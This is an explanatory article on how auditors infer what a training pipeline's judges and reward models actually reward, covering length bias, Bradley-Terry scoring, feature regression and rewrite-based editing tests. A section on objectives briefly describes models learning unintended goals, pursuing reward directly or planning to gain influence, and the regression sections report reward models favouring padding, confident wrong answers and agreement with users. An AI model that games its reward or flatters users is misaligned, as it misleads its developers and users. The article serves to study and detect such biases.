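# Inferring what a training pipeline actually rewards from the outputs it selects

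## What a selection process rewards and how its outputs show it

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. First they train it to predict text from a very large collection. Then, in post-training, they have it write many responses. They score or rank these and adjust the model to make the kinds of response that score well more likely. Whatever does the scoring is a selection process. It may be a group of human raters, a filter that discards some outputs, a reward model (a model trained on preference comparisons that gives a prompt and response a single score) or a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses, usually with written criteria).

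Selection processes often favour features that their designers did not ask for, such as length, a confident tone or a particular word. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the unusually frequent use of goblin metaphors by OpenAI's models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Researchers have several methods for working out what a selection process favours, but they disagree about which to trust.

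### A judge that favours long answers

Take an invented case. A developer asks a judge to grade answers to school science questions and gives it one criterion, correctness. The judge also favours long answers. Nobody wrote that down, and the developer does not know it. Suppose that its scores amount to two points for a correct answer plus one point for every hundred words, and that the model under training gives four answers to the same question:

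| Answer | Correct | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 50 | 2.5 |
| B | yes | 250 | 4.5 |
| C | no | 100 | 1.0 |
| D | no | 300 | 3.0 |

Answer B wins and is correct, so a developer who reads only the winners finds nothing wrong. The fault appears further down the ranking, where D outranks the correct but short A because D is long, even though it is wrong. Length is an unintended criterion, which is a feature that the selection process favours although its designers did not want it to. The judge's effective objective is what it actually favours, which here is the whole rule of two points for correctness and one point per hundred words.

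Real judges have the same fault. Lambert (2025) mentions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, is biased towards longer text and text that resembles its own.

### How comparisons become scores

Many developers do not put the judge directly into training. They collect its verdicts on pairs of responses, or the verdicts of human raters, and train a reward model to reproduce them. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write x for a prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. The model assumes that

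P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. In the invented case, D leads A by half a point, so D has a 62% chance of winning their comparison. B leads A by two points and has an 88% chance of beating it.

The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into one number, r(x, y), the score for response y to prompt x. For each comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, regardless of why that response was chosen. If longer responses are chosen more often than their correctness explains, a reward model that gives points for length has a lower loss than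 one that does not, so training moves the model towards rewarding length.

Two properties of this recipe matter to an auditor. First, as Lambert points out, only score differences count, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since each comparison concerns a single prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 4.5 means little until it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Second, the recipe assumes that one number per response can account for every comparison. Raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A break that assumption, and the fitted scores are a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies what reward a model learns from a given set of comparisons, separately from what makes a reward model good for training. An auditor needs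 to answer the first question before judging the second.

### How scores become behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the language model on the selected responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

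The winning output depends on the candidate pool, the set of outputs the selection process chooses from. The judge picks the correct answer from a pool of A and C but the wrong one from a pool of A and D. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores. D beats A whether the gap is half a point or fifty, so a record of winners doesn't directly show how strongly the process favours length. The selection rule matters too. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the five best responses overall, rather than the best one for each prompt, keeps two from one prompt and none from another. Because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts, the overall rule can favour certain kinds of question, and an auditor could mistake that for a preference among answers.

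Best-of-n can move the output distribution only a limited distance from the starting model. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses an earlier theorem that the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 0.64 for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000.

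Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, over many rounds of sampling and scoring. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and p(y|x) for the same probability under the policy, which is the model in training seen as a distribution over responses. In the classic form, training seeks the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

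where the average runs over the policy's own responses and β, a positive number, sets the price of drifting away from the starting model. The best policy has an exact formula, and it takes four steps to reach:

1. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the whole expression is the average of r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)).
2. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the task into minimising the average of log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.
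3. Let Z(x) be the sum of p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between p(y|x) and the distribution p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), minus log Z(x).
4. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The solution is therefore

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

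Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this maximiser is unique and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007.

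Suppose the starting model gives the four science answers with equal probability, the reward model has learned the judge's rule exactly, and β is 1. After training, the model gives B 72% of the time, D 16%, A 10% and C 2%. The share of correct answers has risen from 50% to 82%, which a developer who tracks accuracy would count as a success. But the average length has also risen, from 175 words to 235, and the model now gives the long wrong answer (D) more often than the short correct one (A). A heavier penalty weakens both effects. With β at 4, only 59% of answers are correct and the model gives B 37% of the time.

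The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. A and B were equally likely before training, and afterwards B is 7.4 times as likely. The logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is exactly what the judge pays for B's extra 200 words. In principle, then, someone who never saw the judge could read its taste for length off the two models.

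The formula describes the best possible policy, but a real training run stops short of it. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, as Lambert reports, and with β at zero the best policy puts all its weight on the top-scoring responses, however small their lead. Best-of-n with a fixed n is not generally guaranteed to come close to the exponential policy either, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). A softened version, which picks among the n candidates at random with odds that rise with the score, converges on that policy as n grows.

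### Three meanings of "objective"

"What a model was trained to do" can mean three things. The intended objective is what the designers wanted, such as correct answers. The effective objective is what the selection process actually rewards, which might be length as well as correctness. The trained model may also acquire an aim of its own, which can differ from both objectives.

A carefully trained reward model can reproduce its raters' preferences faithfully and still miss what its developers wanted. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that "human preferences are not automatically human intent" and describes an OpenAI reward model for web pages, trained on human raters' comparisons of how the pages looked. The model preferred a page with a stronger layout but broken buttons.

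A model can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. During training, nobody could have told from the agent's play whether it was trying to get the coin or just to run right.

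The alignment literature has older names for these gaps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses "outer misalignment" for a mismatch between the ideal objective and the one used to build the system, and "inner misalignment" for a mismatch between the objective used to build the system and the one that best describes its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes a learned system's "behavioral objective" from its "mesa-objective", the goal it pursues internally. The behavioral objective is the reward function that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour assumed to be optimised for it. The difference matters because even a perfect description of what a model does doesn't establish its motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* contrasts several motives that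 would produce the same rewarded behaviour, including a direct pursuit of reward, a long-term plan that requires gaining influence first, and a collection of habits that happened to score well. A model that pads its science answers may do so out of habit or because it expects the grader to count words.

### What an auditor may have to work with

An auditor can use five methods to infer what a pipeline rewards. Regression relates scores to measurable attributes of the outputs, such as word count. Controlled editing changes one attribute of a response and scores it again. A language model can read high- and low-scoring outputs and propose criteria in plain words. The auditor can also inspect a reward model's internals for features that push its score up or down. Inverse reinforcement learning reconstructs the reward from the trained model's behaviour. Which methods are available depends first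 on the auditor's access.

| What the auditor has | Methods open to the auditor |
|---|---|
| Logs of ranked or scored outputs | Regression; criteria proposed by a language model and checked against further logs |
| The ability to score new texts | The above, and controlled editing |
| The weights of the reward model | The above, and inspection of internals |
| Only the trained model and its predecessor | Inverse reinforcement learning, after which the other methods can be turned on the reconstructed reward |

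Logs are more useful when they include the losing candidates as well as the winners, because an auditor can then compare the two. If the logs hold only winners and these are long, the auditor cannot tell whether the judge favours length or the model writes long answers anyway.

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward model just by scoring new texts with it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for unintended criteria using only the model's inputs and outputs. In the science case, an auditor could pad answer A to 250 words without adding content and see its score rise by two points. Sodhi and colleagues also treat the reward model as a black box. They use its preferences between pairs of responses to find a rubric, a list of grading criteria in plain language, that leads a judge to the same verdicts. A judge that already has a written rubric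 still needs this kind of test, since the rubric in the invented case mentions only correctness, and an auditor could not discover a preference for length by reading it.

Access to a reward model's weights lets researchers examine how it computes a score. In a standard reward model, the final layer is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of internal activations, and any way of splitting those activations into meaningful parts also splits the score into contributions from those parts.

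An outside auditor has the least information when they have only the models from before and after post-training, without the original reward or the training logs. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by sampling from both models and fitting a new reward that explains the change. It then analyzes the fitted reward with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active, often interpretable, features. An auditor who can also read the two models' probabilities can compute the log ratio in the previous formula directly, though the formula's conditions still apply.

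### Where the advocates part ways

The oldest disagreement is over whether outputs can show what a pipeline rewards at all. Suppose that in some pool every long answer is also correct. Then the logs fit a judge that rewards length just as well as one that rewards correctness, and more logs of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Controlled editing supplies the missing combinations, such as long, incorrect answers, but Wang and colleagues concede that changing one attribute may change others. Reconstructing rewards from behaviour has a similar problem because, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, several reward functions can produce the same policy.

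Researchers also differ over whether to audit the reward model or the trained model, because a preference in the first may not reach the second. Wang and colleagues found that a leading open reward model often scored responses higher when they had redundant spaces between the words. The exponential formula suggests that such a quirk may not spread far. If a starting model produces triple-spaced text once in a million responses, a bonus of two points at β = 1 raises that to about seven in a million. A preference for length can spread more easily because every model already writes some long answers for training to amplify. The argument for auditing the reward model anyway is that developers can repair it before training with it. Others favor auditing the trained model because users encounter its habits directly.

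One way to test an audit is by prediction. Sodhi and colleagues check whether a judge given their extracted rubric agrees with the reward model on pairs that were not used in the search. But the two can also agree because the rubric contains a criterion that only correlates with the real one, as length may correlate with thoroughness. A stricter test uses a planted criterion, a preference that researchers deliberately put into a selection process or model so that they know what the audit should find. Wang and colleagues injected biases in this way to measure how much their search misses. It is unclear whether planted preferences are as hard to find as those that arise by accident.

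## Regressing scores on measurable features

The simplest audit is to use a script to count the words, list items, bold phrases, hedges and refusals in every logged response, then fit a regression that predicts the score, or the win or loss, from those counts. The regression gives one coefficient per feature, with a margin of error. The auditor does not have to generate new responses or query the reward model again, and can reuse the script on the next reward model.

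The method also compares many features at once on a common scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied it to 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The survey participants had filled in about what they wanted from an AI covered seven attributes, such as factuality and safety, but not length, formatting or refusals.

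A regression can also provide evidence that a suspected feature has little association with the ratings. Phrases of caution had a coefficient of 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.16, so their association with the ratings, given the other features, is probably smaller than half a point.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Write z(y) for the list of feature values of response y and γ for the list of coefficients. For logs of wins and losses, the regression is

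P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(γ · (z(y₁) − z(y₂))),

where the dot means multiplying each difference by its coefficient and adding up the results. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the score. A coefficient of 0.5 means that one extra unit of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.5, or about 1.65. For logs of scores, the auditor can fit a linear version:

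r(x, y) = α(x) + γ · z(y) + error.

Here α(x) is a separate constant for each prompt, which statisticians call a fixed effect. Running this regression on the four science answers, with correctness and length in hundreds of words as the features, gives coefficients of exactly 2 and 1, which are the weights in the judge's hidden rule.

Each prompt gets its own constant because scores for different prompts have no common zero. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a trivia question, 50 and 150 words long, at 5 and 6, and two essays written for another prompt, 500 and 600 words long, at 1 and 2. Within each prompt, the score rises by one point per hundred extra words. In a regression that pools all four responses without these constants, the score falls by 0.8 points per hundred extra words, because the essays are longer and happen to score lower.

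Pooling across prompts can also make a preference look stronger than it is among the candidates that compete in training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Across a benchmark's varied prompts, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the oldest model and 0.27 for one of the strongest. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.10 over the five models. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different prompts. But best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, so the second measurement is closer to what determines which outputs it selects.

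Besides holding the prompt constant, the regression should control for which language model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. If one model in the logs writes answers that are both long and good, its quality will look like a reward for length. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each model and each screen position its own constant term.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the reward depends only on accuracy, but accurate answers tend to be longer. Let A be accuracy and L be length, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The reward is R = A.

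When the reward R equals accuracy A, an auditor who checks one feature at a time finds Cov(A, R) = Cov(A, A) = 1 for accuracy and Cov(L, R) = Cov(L, A) = 0.5 for length L. Length looks rewarded because high-scoring answers tend to be longer, although the reward ignores length.

A joint regression looks for the two coefficients, a for accuracy and b for length, that reproduce both covariances together:

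1. The covariance of accuracy with the reward must come out right, so a + 0.5b = 1.
2. So must the covariance of length with the reward, which gives 0.5a + b = 0.5.
3. The first equation gives a = 1 − 0.5b. Putting this into the second gives 0.5 − 0.25b + b = 0.5, so 0.75b = 0.
4. Hence b = 0 and a = 1.

The regression has recovered the true rule. If the auditor leaves out accuracy, only one equation remains, b = 0.5, and the regression attributes to length an effect that comes from its correlation with accuracy. In general, when the true reward is aA + bL and the correlation between accuracy and length is ρ, a regression on length alone gives length a coefficient of b + ρa.

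Evolutionary biologists use this calculation to measure natural selection on correlated traits, a method Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. If larger birds are more likely to survive a winter and also tend to have longer beaks, the survivors will have longer beaks on average even if beak length didn't affect survival. Lande and Arnold distinguished the selection differential, which is a trait's covariance with fitness, from the selection gradient, which is the trait's coefficient when fitness is regressed on all the measured traits together. The gradient estimates the direct effect of selection on a trait, holding the other measured traits constant.

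An auditor can use the covariances to predict how the outputs will shift and the coefficients to describe the rule that causes the shift. If A and L follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers, the exponential formula with β = 1 raises average accuracy by one standard deviation and average length by half a standard deviation. So a model whose answers grow longer in training may never have been rewarded for length.

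Including accuracy in the regression removes only part of the false reward for length if the auditor measures accuracy badly. Suppose the accuracy labels contain as much noise as signal, so that their variance is 2 instead of 1. The equations become 2a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + b = 0.5, and the solution is a = 0.43 and b = 0.29, so more than half of the false reward remains. Strong correlation between the two features also makes the coefficients less precise. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of each coefficient is 1.33 times what it would be with unrelated features, and at 0.95 it is about ten times as large. At a correlation of 1, as in the pool where every long answer is also correct, the two equations are the same and have no unique solution.

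### Length in the reward models of 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simple method related to regression to estimate how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length alone. They trained reward models and policies, all based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies.

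They sorted the outputs from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket. Training that improved answers of a given length would raise the reward within buckets, while training that only made answers longer would move outputs into higher-scoring buckets and leave the average within each nearly unchanged. They then ran the training again, replacing the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/T − 1|, which is highest when an answer reaches a target length T. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared both trained models with the starting model.

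| Dataset | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and a reward that measured only length did almost as well as the learned one. The estimate that 2% came from other features is unreliable, because training more than doubled the average length and left few length buckets with outputs from both the original and trained models. With a heavier KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share not explained by length rose to 15%.

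The simulated annotators may be biased toward long answers, which would have improved the length-only run's results, but this can't fully explain them. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers on WebGPT were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the length-trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively.

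The reward models were also more biased toward length than their training data, so an auditor who examined only the preference data would have underestimated the problem. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the comparisons, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training data by length reduced the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted the human verdicts only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing.

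### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Public leaderboards brought feature regression into wide use in 2024. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they fitted

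P(m beats b | x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((len_m − len_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d(x)).

The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models, and d(x) stands for the difficulty of the instruction. The ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens out for large values, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. After fitting, they set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate.

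The judge strongly favored longer answers. Telling the baseline model to be detailed rather than concise raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment raised the win rate of a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places in the ranking. Several open models fell eight places or more. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models to compare, the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

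Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length instructions, and its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Part of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful.

Chatbot Arena itself adopted the method a few months after AlpacaEval. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the regression, which adds four style features to the usual contest between models:

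P(left answer wins) = σ(θ_left − θ_right + γ · z).

Each entry of z is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their sum, and then normalised. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02 before normalisation, and two answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression:

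| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The column for lists gives an example from real data. When the regression includes only formatting, voters seem to like lists, with a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient to 0.031, so nearly three quarters of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

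Holding all four features constant also changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to these features.

### What newer reward models favour

The preference for length has since weakened, and in some reward models it has reversed. For each of many school maths problems, Fein and colleagues prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded correct answer (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. Padding the correct answer changed this rate significantly in all five models, but in different directions. The oldest, an OpenAssistant model, did no better than chance when the correct answer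 was concise, but picked it far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, overcorrected and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A length coefficient from 2023 is therefore a poor guide even to the direction of a current reward model's preference.

Hedging had a more consistent effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the confident one. The models also favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Their scores also depended on how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. Removing a single direction from a reward model's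 activations reduced the effects of length and hedging, but did not cleanly remove the tendency to agree with users.

A single coefficient can also misdescribe the shape of a preference. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The reward rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. A straight line would understate the reward for lengthening a short answer and overstate it for a long one. An auditor can correct this within regression by using buckets, a flexible curve or the logarithm of length, as Chen and colleagues did. Dubois and colleagues' tanh and the Arena's ratio serve the same purpose.

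A language model can label features that a script cannot count. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label each dialogue in a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a reward model might pick up by accident. *SEAL* regressed the rewards on the labels, with a constant for each prompt, and called the coefficients "feature imprints". Before fitting, it dropped any feature that the others predicted too well, using a cut-off of five for the variance inflation described above.

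SEAL compared two related reward models, one trained without this dataset and one trained with it. The coefficient on harmlessness was −0.85 without the dataset and 2.09 with it, while the coefficient on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The dataset had largely taught what its designers wanted, but the model still rewarded eloquence. The labels limit how far such coefficients can be trusted. Revel and colleagues found that some coefficients changed when a different language model labelled the features. If the labels for a quality that the model really rewards are noisy, the regression also gives some of the credit to features that correlate with that quality.

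Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the choice of features. A language model proposes surface patterns from examples, written as short pieces of code. A statistical test then keeps the patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. In one section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the odds of rejection were 6.39 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones, and 6.11 times as high for responses with more than three bullet points as for those with three or fewer. In the safety section, the odds of being chosen were 25.5 times as high for responses with an apology as for those without one. In the precise instruction-following section, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the test.

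These ratios describe the benchmark's verdicts, not any reward model's scores. Each is calculated for one pattern at a time, so they resemble the worked example's covariances more than its coefficients. Long responses often contain bullet points, so the ratios for those two features may reflect one underlying difference. The apologies mostly appear in refusals, which are often the right response to a dangerous request.

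### Unmeasured features and meaningful length

Regression can find only the effects of features that somebody measured, and a standard list of features would not have included goblin metaphors or redundant spaces between words. In Chen and colleagues' regression, 12 text features, together with the constants for model and position, explained 26% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. The constants alone explained 20%. When the researchers used the coefficients to predict which of two responses from the same model a person would prefer, they were right 54.8% of the time. The features have a real effect, but most of the variation in ratings came from other sources, including noise.

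The missing feature may also be the quality the designers wanted. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Singhal and colleagues concede that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who preferred a longer response also tended to rate it as more factual, but we can't tell whether those responses contained more facts or only gave that impression. Holding length constant doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes credit for any content that needs the extra words.

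Dubois and colleagues showed how far off a regression can be when it leaves out a quality that affects the scores. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly every short answer then lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Adjusting for length raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

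Even a strong, well-replicated association does not show that a model uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the odds of being contradictions in the training data. But rewriting sentences to remove the pattern had no statistically significant effect on either model's predictions. With only 27 usable pairs, this test could have missed a modest effect.

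Defenders of regression accept most of this and treat the coefficients as a ranked list of candidates for the auditor to check by other means, such as rewriting responses. They can also calculate how strongly an omitted feature would have to affect the score to produce a false coefficient. By the formula in the worked example, an unmeasured quality that correlates with length at 0.5 must raise the score by one point per standard deviation to produce a false length coefficient of 0.5. If the correlation is only 0.2, the quality must raise the score by 2.5 points per standard deviation. An auditor may find only one of these effects plausible.

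The auditor can also measure quality directly where answers can be checked. Fein and colleagues did this with maths problems, and length still changed the scores of all five reward models when correctness was held fixed. Comparing two responses from the same language model is another partial safeguard, because it removes differences in ability between models. Chen and colleagues still found a positive length coefficient of 1.84 points in such pairs.

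Knowing the likely direction of the error also helps in interpreting a coefficient. If longer answers in a pool tend to be better, and the reward favours quality, leaving quality out of the regression pushes the length coefficient up. A positive coefficient might then be an artefact, but a negative one would understate the penalty on length.

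## Editing one feature and scoring again

A regression on logged outputs can make one feature appear to have an effect that actually comes from another that nobody measured. Researchers can avoid this with controlled editing, in which they rewrite a response to change one feature and compare the two scores. If everything else stays the same, only that feature can account for the difference, and researchers don't have to list or measure the others.

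The argument is the same as for clinical trials. Patients who choose a drug may differ from those who refuse it in ways that no record shows, so doctors assign the drug at random. An auditor can do better than random assignment because a reward model can score the same response with and without the attribute, whereas a patient cannot both take the drug and go without it. This works only if somebody can write the second version of the response.

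### The average effect of an attribute

Write y(1) for a version of a response that has the attribute and y(0) for a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. The two form a counterfactual pair. The average effect of the attribute is

average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)),

taken over prompts x and responses. Both scores belong to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores cancels.

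The average depends on which responses go into it. Removing an attribute from responses that have it can change the score by a different amount from adding it to responses that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found substantial gaps between the two effects. An auditor who wants to know whether training will teach a model a new habit needs the effect of adding the attribute, preferably to the model's own responses. The prompts matter too. Wang and colleagues measured seven kinds of formatting in a leading open reward model. Across 512 varied prompts it favoured only bold text, but on 64 requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists.

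In the earlier paper *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used edits to explain a reward model's individual decisions. They rewrote responses to change attributes from a fixed list and recorded whether the model's preference between two responses flipped. They called the rewrites that flipped it counterfactuals and those that didn't semifactuals. The method can show which rewrites would have reversed a particular decision, though it isn't guaranteed to find one. It does not estimate how much an attribute changes the score on average.

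Benchmarks use a harsher version of the same idea. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes removing a superficial feature from the better response in a pair and adding it to the worse one. A judge that relies on the feature will then tend to pick the worse response.

### Rewriting twice

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers ask a language model to do it. They tell it to change only one attribute, but it makes other changes too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which they used for the rewrites, nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. If the reward model penalizes typos, the rewritten responses gain points that have nothing to do with the attribute.

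Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), removes this extra gain by comparing two rewrites with each other:

1. Label each response for whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask the language model to switch the attribute and leave the rest alone.
3. Give it the rewritten version and ask it to switch the attribute back.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
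5. Average these differences over all the responses.

Suppose that an attribute is worth 0.5 points and that any rewrite adds 0.3 points of polish. A response that has the attribute starts at 2.0:

| Version | Has the attribute | Polished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | 2.0 |
| Rewritten once | no | yes | 1.8 |
| Rewritten twice | yes | yes | 2.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests an effect of 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, because the polish offsets most of the loss. The two rewrites are equally polished, so comparing them gives the true value, 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5.

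For a response that starts without the attribute, the error goes the other way. An original at 1.5 rises to 2.3 when the rewriter adds both the attribute and polish, which suggests an effect of 0.8. Rewriting that version to remove the attribute gives 1.8, so the difference between the two rewrites is again 0.5. If half the responses in a dataset have the attribute, the errors from single rewrites cancel and the average happens to be correct. If 70% have it, the average is 0.38 instead of 0.5. The errors also don't cancel when responses in one group need more polish than those in the other.

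RATE depends on the polish being added only once. If the second rewrite added another 0.1, the twice-rewritten response would score 2.4 and the estimate would rise to 0.6. Reber and colleagues state the assumption in terms of probability. The features that the rewriter alters by accident must follow the same distribution after every rewrite, whichever way it switches the attribute. They also assume that the score is a sum,

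r = f(attribute, features the rewriter leaves alone) + g(features it alters by accident).

On average, g is then the same for both rewrites and cancels in the difference, which leaves the effect of the attribute on f. The two assumptions are sufficient for this method but may not be necessary. When the second one fails, RATE measures the effect in polished text. If an attribute is worth 0.5 points in a rough draft but only 0.2 in a tidy one, the estimate will be near 0.2.

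An auditor can see the effect of the polish by comparing the scores of the original and the second rewrite, since both have the attribute. In the example, the scores differ by 0.3. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift of this kind when they rewrote the sentiment of dialogue responses twice. Two more rewrites would test whether further rewriting adds more polish. If it doesn't, the fourth rewrite should on average score the same as the second.

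### Tests where the answer is known

Reber and colleagues checked RATE on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. In one review, with typos in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite comparison therefore attributes a two-point loss to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos moved the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in averages further from zero, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

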